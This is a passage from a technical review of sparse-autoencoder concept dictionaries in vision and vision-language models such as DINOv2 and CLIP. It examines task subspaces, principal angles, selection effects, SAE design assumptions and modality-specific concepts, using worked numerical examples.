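There is some evidence that SAEs leave gaps of this kind. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that the atom nominally representing a concept in a standard SAE can be inactive on parts of that concept, and attributes this to treating tokens as independent. Its alternative, Spatial-SAE, produced more region-shaped features on DINOv2 activations with all four sparsity rules tested, but its reconstructions lost some fine detail. If "Elsewhere" concepts were also active on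 the object in a Spatial-SAE, that would suggest that the ordinary SAE had caused the gap.

A more direct test would measure the activations' component along the "Elsewhere" atom, without using the SAE's codes. If the concept is shared context, this component should be about as large on the rabbit as on the grass. If the model represents "not the object", it should be much smaller on the rabbit. Researchers would have to account for interference from other concepts.

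Replacing the rabbit with a fox would also help show whether the concept means "a rabbit is elsewhere" or just "an animal is elsewhere". Masking cannot show this because it removes the rabbit altogether.

The masking results suggest that the concept depends on the object, but they don't yet show that the model learned negation, since shared context and a sparse encoder could produce the same maps. "Negation" is also a confusing description of the concept's role in classification, because if the concept's alignment with "rabbit" is positive, the grass patches add to the rabbit score.

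### Boundary concepts

In segmentation, the 50 most important concepts are all active mainly along the outlines of objects. Fel and colleagues show examples on limbs, animal ears, towers and rooflines, and in each case the activation follows a narrow band around the edge.

The contribution formula ranks these concepts, but the "boundary" label comes from looking at activation maps. A baseline would make the label easier to assess, because boundaries cover much of an image at this resolution. An object that fills 8 by 8 patches has 28 patches just inside its edge and 36 just outside it, which is 64 of the image's 256 patches. A concept active at random would therefore have a quarter of its activation next to the boundary. ADE20k includes object outlines, so researchers could measure this share for each of the top 50 concepts and compare it with the share for a random set of atoms.

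A result about 50 of 32,000 concepts isn't enough to support the abstract's claim that segmentation relies "exclusively" on boundary detectors. The probe also has to label the inside of a wall or a field, far from any boundary, and an outline alone doesn't show whether an object is a tower or a tree. The boundary concepts may therefore also carry information about the category. That would fit the published examples, in which different concepts mark the edges of different kinds of object. Removing the top 50 concepts and measuring accuracy separately at the edges of objects and inside them would show what the probe uses these concepts for.

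### Three kinds of depth cue

A single photograph contains several cues to depth. Parallel lines converge with distance, shadows reveal shape, and texture becomes finer or more blurred. To find out which cues the depth concepts depend on, Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways and measured how the activations of the 100 most important concepts changed:

| Manipulation | Intended effect |
|---|---|
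| Local median blur | suppress shadows |
| Global blur | remove fine detail |
| High-pass filter | emphasize geometric patterns |
| Soft edge enhancement | keep contours |
| Geometric warping | distort perspective |

This gave each concept a profile of five responses, and the profiles formed three clusters on a UMAP plot. The first cluster was sensitive to warping and high-pass filtering. The researchers labelled it projective geometry because its example images showed converging lines. The second responded mainly to the median blur and contained concepts for soft lighting gradients and cast shadows. The third responded to both kinds of blur and contained concepts for abrupt changes in texture or sharpness, which the researchers call local frequency transitions.

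The names of the clusters depend on the example images as well as on the measured changes in activation. A median blur removes fine texture as well as shadows, so a concept that is sensitive to it isn't necessarily a shadow concept. The three families also leave out many concepts with mixed profiles. Fel and colleagues say in their blog post that most of the depth concepts are sensitive to more than one type of cue and that only a subset is strongly selective. The families are therefore better understood as tendencies than as separate sets of detectors.

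The families may also not be specific to depth. Warping and blurring change many properties of an image, so concepts for fur or buildings might form similar clusters. Repeating the analysis on 100 concepts that matter little for depth would test this. To show that the probe relies on a particular cue, researchers would also need to take scenes where the other cues are weak, remove one family of concepts at a time, and measure how much the estimated depth changes.

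## Do the concepts used for one task share a subspace?

The concepts that matter most for one task in DINOv2 have more similar directions than randomly chosen concepts and span fewer dimensions. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because Fel and colleagues chose the concepts partly for their alignment with the task's probe. Experiments on the probes give better evidence that a task can rely on few dimensions.

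### Atoms and probe weights

"Task subspace" can mean either the span of the atoms that the task relies on, which is the set of all weighted sums of those atoms, or the span of the probe's weight vectors. The probe's scores depend only on the part of an activation that lies in the span of its weight vectors, so moving the activation at right angles to all of them doesn't change the scores.

The span of a probe's weights can differ a great deal from the span of the dictionary atoms that raise its score. Suppose a probe in three dimensions has a single weight vector w = (1, 0, 0), and the dictionary contains the atoms (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). Both atoms have a cosine of 0.6 with w, so both raise the score. The atoms span a plane, and the line spanned by w does not lie in it. In 768 dimensions, an atom with a cosine of 0.11 to w has about 99% of its squared length orthogonal to w. Atoms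 that span many dimensions can therefore raise the score of a probe whose weights span very few.

### How to compare two subspaces

A singular value decomposition (SVD) of a set of atoms or weight vectors gives perpendicular directions and a singular value for each. How quickly the singular values fall matters more than the dimension of the span, because 100 atoms will almost always span exactly 100 dimensions. Researchers usually keep the directions with the largest values and treat their span as the subspace.

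Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions that are each perpendicular to the first direction chosen from their own subspace, and so on. If the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of AᵀB.

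For example, let one plane contain (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the other contain (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then AᵀB has 1 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The principal angles are 0 and 53 degrees, and the first is 0 because the planes share a line. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a paper on the language model Llama, measures overlap by averaging the cosines, which gives 0.8 here. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) averages the squared cosines, which gives 0.68.

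An overlap of 0.68 sounds high, but two random planes in three dimensions have an average squared cosine of 0.67. For random subspaces of n dimensions in a space of d dimensions, the expected value is n/d:

| Dimensions of each subspace | Expected overlap in 768 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.65 |

In a 768-dimensional space, any two 500-dimensional subspaces share at least 232 dimensions. Any reported overlap therefore needs a baseline computed from subspaces of the same size. *Arithmetic in the Wild* uses 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces as its baseline.

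### The top concepts for each task in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues took the 100 most important concepts for each of three tasks, classification, segmentation and depth, and computed the cosines between all pairs within each set. For every task, the concepts were more similar to one another than those in random subsets of the dictionary. The singular values of each set also fell much faster than those of random subsets, especially for segmentation and depth.

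As with the whole dictionary, the pairwise cosines and the participation ratio largely measure the same thing. For 100 atoms, a root-mean-square cosine of 0.036, which is typical of random vectors, gives a participation ratio of about 89 dimensions. A value of 0.1 gives about 50, and 0.2 gives about 20.

Fel and colleagues then took the top 500 concepts for each task and used PCA to project each set into two dimensions. The segmentation concepts formed an arc, and the depth concepts formed two groups. The classification concepts were widely scattered, and a random set of 500 concepts showed no visible structure. They suggest that the two depth groups may reflect different kinds of depth cue, although they identified three kinds.

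Plots like these leave out most of the geometry. If the 500 atoms were evenly spread, the best two dimensions would capture only about 1.3% of their variance, so one would expect a random set to look scattered. PCA also often produces an arc when items change gradually along a single gradient, in which case the curve has no special meaning. Because each set has its own projection, the plots cannot show whether the segmentation and depth subspaces overlap.

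### How selection makes atoms similar

Atoms chosen for their alignment with one readout share a component by construction. Let w be the readout's direction, with length 1. Each chosen atom can be split into a part along w and a remainder at right angles to it:

dᵢ = tᵢw + rᵢ,

where tᵢ is the cosine between the atom and w. The cosine between two chosen atoms is then

dᵢ · dⱼ = tᵢtⱼ + rᵢ · rⱼ.

If the remainders point in random directions, the last term averages to zero, so two atoms that each have a cosine of about t with the readout have an expected cosine of about t² with each other, even if they have nothing else in common.

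For evenly spread directions, this effect is small. The cosines between 32,000 random directions and a fixed w have a standard deviation of 0.036. The top 100 (0.3%) average about three standard deviations above zero, so t is about 0.11 and t² about 0.012. That would shift a histogram of cosines by only a third of its standard deviation. The largest singular value of the set would rise from about 1.35 to about 1.5, and the others would barely change. Selecting from an evenly spread dictionary therefore cannot make the whole curve of singular values fall steeply.

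But the DINOv2 dictionary is uneven, and selection has a larger effect when atoms fill fewer dimensions. The following figures are for 32,000 atoms spread evenly over a smaller number of dimensions, with the top 100 chosen by alignment with one readout:

| Dimensions filled | Average cosine with the readout (t) | Expected cosine between chosen atoms (t²) |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| 300 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
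| 100 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

The real dictionary doesn't match any single row of the table, because its singular values decline gradually. But the table shows that the same selection rule can produce either negligible or large similarity.

A trained probe may also point towards the crowded part of the dictionary. Each training step adds a combination of activations to the probe's weights, so the weights tend to grow along directions where activations vary strongly. If the SAE also has more atoms along those directions, as Fel and colleagues suggest, a probe trained on almost any task would select atoms from this crowded region.

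The importance formula multiplies alignment by a concept's mean code, so a very common concept can reach the top 100 with little alignment. This weakens the selection effect, but common concepts might be similar to one another for reasons unrelated to any task.

### A control with a random readout

Random subsets of atoms, the control that Fel and colleagues used, have not gone through any selection for alignment. They show that the task's concepts are unusual within the dictionary, but not that the task is the reason. A fairer control would apply the same selection with a meaningless readout:

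1. Rotate all of the probe's weight vectors together by a random rotation. This keeps their number, their lengths and the angles between them, but points them somewhere else.
2. Recompute every concept's contribution with the real mean codes, and take the top 100.
3. Measure the cosines and singular values of this set.
4. Repeat for many rotations, and compare the results with those for the real probe.

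Selection alone would not explain similarity beyond that of the rotated probes. But rotated probes no longer follow the variance of the activations, so a second control should use probes trained on shuffled labels. These learn nothing useful about the task, but their weights still come from the same activations.

Fel and colleagues ran neither control, though both would take little extra work because the dictionary and the mean codes already exist. The top concepts selected for each task are similar, but without these controls, their similarity is weak evidence that DINOv2 reserves a subspace for each task.

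### The number of outputs

The three probes also differ in their outputs, and this alone could affect how similar their concepts are. Suppose the chosen atoms divide equally among g unrelated outputs, and each atom has a cosine of t with its own output. Only about one pair in g shares an output, so the average cosine due to selection is about t²/g, compared with t² for a single output. With t = 0.3, it would be 0.09 for one output and about 0.009 for ten.

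Classification has 1,000 categories, many of them unrelated, so its top concepts may look scattered because they contribute to different outputs. If neighbouring depth ranges have similar weights, the depth probe effectively has only a few outputs, and its concepts will look more alike.

The same reasoning offers another explanation for the two groups of depth concepts. Suppose the weights for near ranges point along w and those for far ranges point along −w. Atoms chosen for near ranges would have an expected cosine of t² with one another and −t² with atoms chosen for far ranges. A plot would then show two groups even if the concepts in each responded to a mixture of perspective, shadow and texture. Colouring each concept by the depth range it contributes to most would test this explanation.

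To compare tasks fairly, researchers could give every probe the same number of outputs, for example by merging the depth ranges into ten and choosing ten categories for each of the other tasks. The outputs would still be more closely related in some tasks than in others, so researchers should also compare the probes' singular values.

### Restricting a probe to a few directions

Measuring the probe's own subspace avoids the selection problem because it doesn't require choosing atoms. This method computes the SVD of a trained probe's weights, keeps the k directions with the largest singular values, and discards the part of each activation outside their span. If the probe still works, those k directions are enough for its task.

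Suppose a depth probe has the weights (2, 0.5, 0) for "near" and (−2, 0.5, 0) for "far". The SVD gives the first coordinate a singular value of 2.83, the second 0.71 and the third 0. For the activation (1, 2, 5), the full probe gives scores of 3 and −1. With k = 1, the scores become 2 and −2. The answer is still "near" and the gap between the scores is still 4, because the second coordinate adds the same amount to both scores.

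In July 2026, researchers published such an intervention on DINOv2, iBOT and a masked autoencoder (MAE). An MAE learns by reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches, while iBOT combines predicting hidden patches with the student–teacher training that DINOv2 also uses. The probes predicted geometric properties of a scene, such as depth and surface normals (the direction each surface faces).

In DINOv2, a probe restricted to k = 8 directions performed nearly as well as the full linear probe up to layer 11 of 24, but fell behind from about layer 12. In the MAE, the same restriction reduced performance from the earliest layers onwards. iBOT also needed more directions than DINOv2, although its early layers showed some of DINOv2's pattern. With 64 or 128 directions, the restricted probes came close to the full linear probe at nearly every layer in all three models.

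These results support the idea that geometry occupies a low-dimensional subspace, but the number of dimensions depends on the model and the layer. They also complicate the comparison with Fel and colleagues' depth concepts, which come from the output of a smaller, 12-layer DINOv2. If the smaller model behaves similarly, geometry is most compact before its last layer.

For DINOv2, training the probes three times from different random starting points gave subspaces with a similarity above 0.93 for k up to 16, but the similarity was low for k of 64 or more. The strongest directions are therefore reproducible, while many of the weaker ones depend on the run.

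A separate probe received activations from four layers at once. The researchers measured how much of its total squared weight, which they call energy, fell on each layer:

| Layer | DINOv2 | MAE | iBOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.2% | 19.5% | 26.9% |
| 12 | 35.8% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| 18 | 36.7% | 32.7% | 22.4% |
| 24 | 10.3% | 19.4% | 22.3% |

In DINOv2, the two middle layers received over 72% of the energy, and the last layer only about 10%. These shares need careful interpretation because the weights also depend on the scale of the activations. If a layer's activations double in size, the probe needs only half the weight to produce the same scores, and that layer's energy falls to a quarter.

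Probes trained on one layer at a time avoid this problem, and their performance on geometry also peaked before the last layer. On indoor scenes from the NYUv2 dataset, DINOv2's performance peaked at layer 18 for surface normals, layer 21 for depth and layer 24 for segmentation. In MAE and iBOT, surface normals also peaked earlier than the other tasks, but the peaks for depth and segmentation were less clearly separated. In DINOv2's last layers, depth therefore becomes harder to decode linearly as segmentation improves, although this does not show that one causes the other.

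The models also contained depth information that no linear probe could read. A small non-linear decoder that could combine neighbouring patches performed better than the linear probes, by a substantial margin at most layers of the MAE and iBOT. A low-dimensional linear subspace may therefore account for what a linear probe can read without containing everything the model represents about depth.

Keeping only k directions also cannot show that the other directions lack the information, since the model may store it more than once. To test whether they lack it, one can remove the k directions and train a new probe on what remains.

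### Do different tasks use the same subspace?

Different tasks can rely on different atoms and still share a subspace. For example, the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The small overlap between the top concepts for DINOv2's three tasks therefore does not show that the tasks use separate subspaces. The principal angles between the three probes' weights would show whether they do, but Fel and colleagues do not report them.

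Neuroscientists call a representation factorized when different kinds of information occupy subspaces that do not interfere. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, distinguish factorization from invariance, in which a representation discards some information altogether. If depth and category occupied factorized subspaces, one could change without affecting the readout of the other.

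Results for other vision models are mixed, partly because the studies compare different kinds of subspace. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) examines a version of the image model EVA-02 fine-tuned for three kinds of recognition. It defines each task's subspace as the span of enough principal components to account for 99% of the variance in that task's activations. The largest principal angle between any two of these subspaces was below 0.001, so they overlapped almost completely. A linear classifier could still separate the activations by task.

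This is possible because two groups of activations can vary along the same directions but have different averages. A threshold of 99% also includes weak directions and counts them as much as strong ones. So the activations for different tasks may span the same subspace even if their probes use only small, separate parts of it.

The subspaces for different categories within one task can become more separate in deeper layers. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) measured the smallest principal angle between the activation subspaces of different image classes. The angles were small in the early layers and grew with depth.

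Overlap also appears when researchers adapt one model to several tasks. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* starts with CLIP and fine-tunes its image encoder separately on eight datasets. It then compares the input directions along which each task changed the weights most. Every pair of tasks overlapped more than the 0.018 expected by chance:

| Pair of datasets | Overlap |
|---|---|
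| MNIST and SVHN (handwritten digits and house numbers) | 0.338 |
| DTD and SUN397 (textures and scenes) | 0.206 |
| EuroSAT and Cars (satellite images and car models) | 0.144 |

The subspaces for the two datasets of digits overlapped the most, as expected if similar tasks rely on similar directions. But even the subspaces for satellite images and cars overlapped eight times as much as random ones. These are subspaces of weight changes, and fine-tuning may favour directions that are already strong in the model, so the result does not show how the original CLIP arranges information for each task.

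### What happens when a subspace is removed?

If tasks depend on separate subspaces, removing one subspace should harm only its own task. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a selective effect like this in a vision-language model. For each of several SAE atoms related to spatial relations, the researchers removed the component of the activations along that atom. Accuracy on questions about spatial relations fell by 9–16 points on average, while accuracy on general yes-or-no questions about images changed by at most one point. As a control, they also removed random features from the same layer. They changed only the text tokens, so the experiment concerns how the language part of the model uses spatial information and does not test the image tokens.

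The same subspace can help one task and hinder another, as experiments that remove positional information from vision models show. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) found that DINOv3 patches from the same location in unrelated images had spuriously similar activations. To remove the effect of position, they passed an image of random noise through the model, computed the SVD of the resulting patch activations, and removed the 500 strongest directions from the activations of real images.

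Removing the subspace improved accuracy on semantic correspondence, in which the model has to find the same part of an object, such as an ear, in two different images. With the most lenient tolerance, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 66.4% for DINOv3 Base, but only from 66.8% to 67.1% for DINOv2, where the positional effect was much weaker. It also improved the segmentation of objects in a new image from a single labelled example, raising the score on the COCO dataset from 54.5% to 57.6%. As more directions were removed, the gains levelled off and eventually reversed.

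Cuttano and colleagues used the reduced activations only to match patches between images. They kept the original activations for grouping patches within an image, because spatial structure is useful there. They also point out that position can help with ordinary segmentation, since sky is usually at the top of a photograph.

The 500 directions probably represent more than position. Two dimensions are enough to specify a patch's coordinates, and Fel and colleagues found a positional subspace of about two dimensions in DINOv2's last layers. The activations for a noise image also contain whatever else the model computes from noise. Removing 500 random directions instead, or 500 directions from the dictionary, would show how much of the gain is specific to position.

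It is less clear when removing position does harm. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *FoRIS* that position is useful in domains with a regular layout, such as lung scans. Their method therefore removes the positional subspace only when the labelled object and the new image have a similarity below 0.80. But a regular layout is evidently not enough to make removal harmful. When Cuttano and colleagues removed this subspace from the DINOv3 activations used by another segmentation method, the score on chest X-rays rose from 56.1% to 60.0%.

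Some information about position may also remain after a single probe's subspace is removed. *Franca* (2025), which introduces another self-supervised image model, trains a linear probe to predict each patch's two coordinates, subtracts the plane the probe uses, and repeats these steps. Repeating them would be unnecessary if the first plane contained all the linearly readable information about position. Afterward, clusters of patches depended less on position.

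A model may not need much positional information for segmentation. *What DINO saw* (2026) describes a version of DINOv2 retrained with ALiBi, a position encoding that reduces positional bias. Across three benchmarks, linear segmentation probes performed about as well on this version, and on one without position encodings, as on the original. Retraining changes the whole model, though, so this is weaker evidence about separate subspaces than removing a subspace from fixed activations.

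The corresponding experiment in DINOv2 would train probes for depth, segmentation and classification, remove the leading directions of one probe at a time, and retrain all three on what remains. The control would remove random subspaces that hold the same amount of variance. If removing the depth directions hurt only depth prediction, that would be much stronger evidence for a task-specific subspace than similarity between atoms is.

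## Do the findings hold for other methods and models?

It is not yet clear whether the geometry of the DINOv2 dictionary would appear with other extraction methods or in other models. The uneven spread, the opposite pairs and the similarity among a task's atoms all come from one dictionary, and the method used to extract it could partly explain each of them. Studies of other SAEs and other models show that the choice of method strongly affects which concepts appear, but few measured the angles between atoms.

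### Each method assumes a shape

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every type of SAE assumes a shape for concepts and misses concepts that don't have it. An encoder computes a score for each atom, then replaces the list of scores with the nearest list that its rule allows. ReLU allows any list without negative entries, and TopK also limits the list to at most k non-zero entries. So a ReLU atom is active for every input on one side of a flat boundary, regardless of the other atoms' scores, while a TopK atom's score must also be among the k highest.

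Two SAEs can therefore find different concepts in the same activations. Suppose a dataset contains three kinds of token:

| Token | Activation | Codes in a ReLU SAE (rabbit, brown) | Codes in a TopK SAE with k = 1 (rabbit, brown, brown rabbit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | (3, 0) | 3, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Brown | (0, 3) | 0, 3 | 0, 3, 0 |
| Brown rabbit | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0, 2.12 |

The third TopK atom is (0.71, 0.71), and both SAEs reconstruct all three activations exactly. The ReLU SAE cannot have an atom that is active only on brown rabbits. The brown rabbit activation is halfway between the other two, so any atom's score on brown rabbits is the average of its scores on the other two tokens. If that average is positive, at least one of those two scores is also positive, and the atom is active there too. The TopK atom for brown rabbits also has positive scores on the other tokens,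 but the rabbit or brown atom scores higher there, so TopK sets the brown rabbit atom to zero.

The two dictionaries have different geometries, although the activations are identical. The ReLU atoms are at right angles to each other. The TopK atoms look crowded because the extra atom has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the other two.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They define a concept as a set of examples rather than as a direction. A single ReLU atom can separate a concept from all other examples only if the convex hulls of the two sets of activations do not touch. Several atoms together can separate concepts that a single atom cannot. In the table, for example, "brown rabbit" is exactly the set of tokens on which the rabbit and brown atoms are both active. Most of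 their theorems cover only ReLU, because the region where a TopK atom is active can consist of several separate pieces.

They apply this framework to DINOv3, using 768-dimensional embeddings of images from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They train ReLU and TopK SAEs with different widths and sparsity levels, rank the atoms by how well each one identifies a class, and then require the best few to be active together. This tests where atoms are active, which depends on the encoder. Because it does not measure the angles between atoms, it cannot confirm or refute the findings about DINOv2.

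Rocchi and colleagues propose comparing dictionaries by their concept cones, which depends less on the choice of atoms. A dictionary's concept cone is the set of all sums of its atoms with non-negative weights. The two dictionaries in the table have the same cone, the quarter of the plane between "rabbit" and "brown". To check whether a dictionary is plausible, they test whether a few of its atoms, with non-negative weights, can rebuild each direction learned from human labels. The number of atoms used matters because a large dictionary's cone may cover the whole space, and the dictionary could then rebuild any direction.

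The DINOv2 dictionary allows only about eight active atoms per token, so it may contain many combined atoms like "brown rabbit". An atom that merges n unrelated concepts in equal amounts has a cosine of 1/√n with each of them, or 0.5 for four concepts. Such atoms would add to the crowding. Retraining with a limit of 32 or 64 would show how much of the uneven spread depends on this limit.

### Does the convex hull create the geometry?

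The convex-hull constraint could also influence the results. If an atom u and an opposite atom −cu both lie in the hull, so does every weighted average of them. One of those averages is zero:

(c × u + 1 × (−cu)) / (c + 1) = 0.

Two atoms can therefore be exact opposites only if the hull contains the origin. The hull always contains the origin if researchers first subtract the average activation, because the average of all the activations is then the origin.

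Without this step, the activations may all point partly in a shared direction. Suppose each has a cosine of at least r with that direction. Every weighted average then does too, and the cosine between two atoms cannot fall below 2r² − 1:

| Smallest cosine with the shared direction (r) | Lowest possible cosine between two atoms |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.98 |
| 0.3 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 |

Brzozowski and Chung's rabbit centroids would fall near the last row if they were all equally close to the shared direction. Fel and colleagues do not mention subtracting the average for the 32,000-atom dictionary, but it contains nearly opposite pairs of atoms, which suggests that they did subtract it or that some activations had almost no shared component.

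If the average was subtracted from the activations, the constraint allows atoms to point in any direction in which the activations vary. The origin then lies in the interior of the hull, so a short enough step from it in any of these directions stays inside. The constraint limits only an atom's length, and larger codes can make up for a short atom.

The constraint can still make the atoms uneven through how they start and how they move. Suppose the centroids have a standard deviation of 10 along one coordinate and 1 along another. Averaging four random centroids halves both values but leaves the ratio at 10 to 1. After scaling to length 1, most of these averages point nearly along the first coordinate, so a dictionary of them would look uneven before training. If the centroids follow a normal distribution, the root-mean-square cosine between two such averages is 0.91, compared with 0.71 for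 evenly spread directions in a plane.

Training can strengthen this effect. In an ordinary SAE, gradient descent changes the dictionary D in proportion to the gradient G. In an archetypal SAE, D = WC, and training changes the weights W instead. The resulting change in the dictionary is proportional to

G CᵀC,

where C contains the centroids. In the example, the extra factor CᵀC makes atoms move 100 times as fast along the first coordinate as along the second for the same gradient. This calculation leaves out the rule that the weights must sum to 1. Fel and colleagues also used the optimizer Adam, which rescales each step, so the real ratio would be different.

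Fel and colleagues do not report a comparison with an unconstrained SAE, which would show how much this matters. There is reason to expect a difference, because the atoms of an ordinary TopK SAE lie much further from the data than archetypal atoms and need not share the data's uneven spread. They could be more evenly spread than archetypal atoms or crowded in a different way.

### Spatial-SAE

An ordinary SAE also treats the patches of an image as independent. Its loss is a sum over tokens, so shuffling the patches along with their codes doesn't change it. But *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* reports that, in DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than an equal number of patches from elsewhere in the same image.

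The paper's alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's code into two parts. The smooth part s represents content that continues across neighbouring patches, such as grass. The local part r represents what is specific to a patch, such as an edge or a small object. The loss contains the usual reconstruction error, a sparsity penalty on each part, and a spatial term:

(μ/2) × [Σ wᵢⱼ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ Σ ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ wᵢⱼ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²].

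The sums with wᵢⱼ run over pairs of neighbouring patches, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of each pair. The number μ sets the strength of the whole term, and κ is just large enough to keep the penalty on the local part from becoming negative.

For one atom on four patches in a row, with all weights equal to 1 and κ = 3.41, the penalties before multiplying by μ/2 are:

| Codes | Sum of codes | Penalty if smooth | Penalty if local |
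|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 23.3 |
| 2, 0, 2, 0 | 4 | 12 | 15.3 |

An ordinary SAE's sparsity penalty is the same whether the active patches are adjacent or scattered. Spatial-SAE splits the code into a smooth part and a local part, each with its own atoms. The penalty on the smooth part is lower when active patches are adjacent, and the penalty on the local part is lower when they are scattered. The encoder estimates a patch's smooth code from its neighbours alone, then fits the local code to whatever remains.

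The first test used synthetic activations with known concepts on a grid of 16 by 16 patches. For each of four sparsity rules, the researchers trained 300 matched pairs of SAEs, one ordinary and one spatial. The table shows how often Spatial-SAE did better:

| Sparsity rule | Recovery of the true concepts | Reconstruction (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 0% |
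| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% |

The paper reports this as an improvement in 288 of 300 settings, which matches the average recovery rate of 96% across the four rules. The result for ReLU alone was clearly lower. The synthetic data also combined smooth regions with small local spots, which suits a method built around that distinction, although the data did not follow the method's assumptions exactly. Spatial-SAE identified the active concepts better than a two-part SAE without the spatial term, with an F1 score up to 6.9 points higher, so having two parts does not explain the whole gain.

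The second test used real DINOv2 Base activations from ADE20k. For each labelled category, the researchers found the single atom that detected it best and expressed its F1 score as a percentage of a linear probe's score. With TopK, this percentage was 57.5 for the ordinary SAE and 65.4 for Spatial-SAE. A measure of how much more similar codes are within a labelled region than across its border was also higher for Spatial-SAE, at 25.9 compared with 15.5. However, Spatial-SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately. Its R² was 0.11 lower for patterns that change slowly across the image and 0.37 lower for the finest detail.

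ADE20k labels whole regions, so these measures favour an SAE whose codes cover regions. According to the paper, the loss is mainly at high spatial frequencies, "where concepts do not live". That claim is hard to reconcile with the finding that the top 50 segmentation concepts in the 32,000-atom dictionary all follow object outlines, because a narrow outline is fine detail at the scale of patches. The local part of the code should be able to represent outlines, but the large loss at high frequencies suggests that it misses some of them.

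The results are another reason to suspect that an ordinary SAE adds some crowding itself. If it splits grass among several atoms, one for each scattered set of patches, those atoms will probably share a "grass" component and have positive cosines with each other. An SAE that uses one atom for the whole region would have fewer such pairs. Comparing cosines within each kind of dictionary would test this, but the tests above measure only where atoms are active and how well they reconstruct the model's activations.

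### Stable and unstable concepts in vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP place images and texts in one shared space, where a picture and its caption should have similar vectors. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on four of these models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. They define a concept's energy as its average code, and found that 512 of 4,096 concepts had 99% of the total.

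Atoms with more energy were more stable. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the average cosine between matched atoms was only 0.16 for the whole dictionary but 0.92 for the 512 atoms with the most energy. If both figures describe the same runs, the other 3,584 atoms averaged about 0.05, so they were nearly unrelated from one run to the next. Changing the mix of images and texts in the training data also changed the rare concepts much more than the common ones.

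Only 1.6% of pairs in such a dictionary consist of two high-energy atoms, so a histogram of cosines mostly describes atoms that another run would not find. The histogram could still be reproducible, since two sets of random vectors, for example, have no vectors in common but almost the same distribution of cosines. Researchers could test whether the DINOv2 results depend on rare atoms by weighting each pair by its energy, or by retraining the dictionary and comparing the distributions.

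### Image-only and text-only concepts

Papadimitriou and colleagues also computed a modality score for each concept by dividing its average code on images by the sum of its average codes on images and on texts. A score of 1 means the concept is active only on images, and a score of 0 means it is active only on texts. In all four models, most concepts scored close to 0 or 1, including nearly all of the high-energy concepts.

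Many of these concepts nevertheless had directions that barely distinguished images from texts. Papadimitriou and colleagues explain this by the sparsity rule, which can turn a small difference in the model into an absolute difference in the SAE's codes. Suppose a concept's scores are spread evenly from 1.0 to 1.8 on images and from 1.2 to 2.0 on texts, and the SAE keeps only scores above 1.8. The concept is then active only on texts, but a classifier that used the scores before this cutoff to tell texts from images would be right only 62.5% of the time.

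They also looked for image and text concepts that belong together. Their bridge score multiplies how strongly two concepts are active on matching images and captions by the cosine between their atoms. High scores linked many image concepts to text concepts with related meanings, so concepts active on only one type of input can still be part of a shared structure.

A different explanation is that the model itself uses different directions for the same concept in images and text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this on CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2 in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, then used captioned photographs to find pairs of concepts that tended to be active together. Pairs whose activations were more strongly correlated had more similar directions, but even those with a correlation of at least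 0.8 were usually not aligned. An image concept and a text concept for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine similarity of 0.58.

If the directions differ, an SAE trained on both kinds of input may learn two atoms for one concept. Lee, Kwon and colleagues prove that giving each direction its own atom minimizes the reconstruction error when concepts are rare and there are enough atoms. Forcing the two directions to share an atom makes the codes easier to compare but worsens the reconstruction.

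Part of the gap between the two SAEs may be retraining noise. One control would be to train two SAEs on images alone, match their concepts by correlation in the same way, and measure how far the cosines between matched concepts fall below 1.

The gap between the average image embedding and the average text embedding could also explain some of the difference. Suppose the image atom for baseball is u + g and the text atom is u − g. Here u is the shared concept, and g is at right angles to u and marks the type of input. The formula for the two shirts gives a cosine of 0.58 between the atoms if g is about half as long as u. The model could then have one baseball direction and one image–text direction, which the two SAEs combined differently.

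Researchers could use labels to check this without an SAE. They could subtract the average embedding of photographs without baseball from the average embedding of photographs with baseball, then do the same for captions. Each subtraction would cancel the overall gap between images and texts. If the two resulting directions still differed by more than the sampling error, the difference would come from the model rather than from an SAE.

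### Shared structure across models

Different models can represent similar relationships between images without having dictionaries of the same shape. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) describes a representation as a sparse list of the concepts in the input, multiplied by a model-specific dictionary. The similarity of two inputs then has three parts: the concepts they share, interference between their other concepts, and noise.

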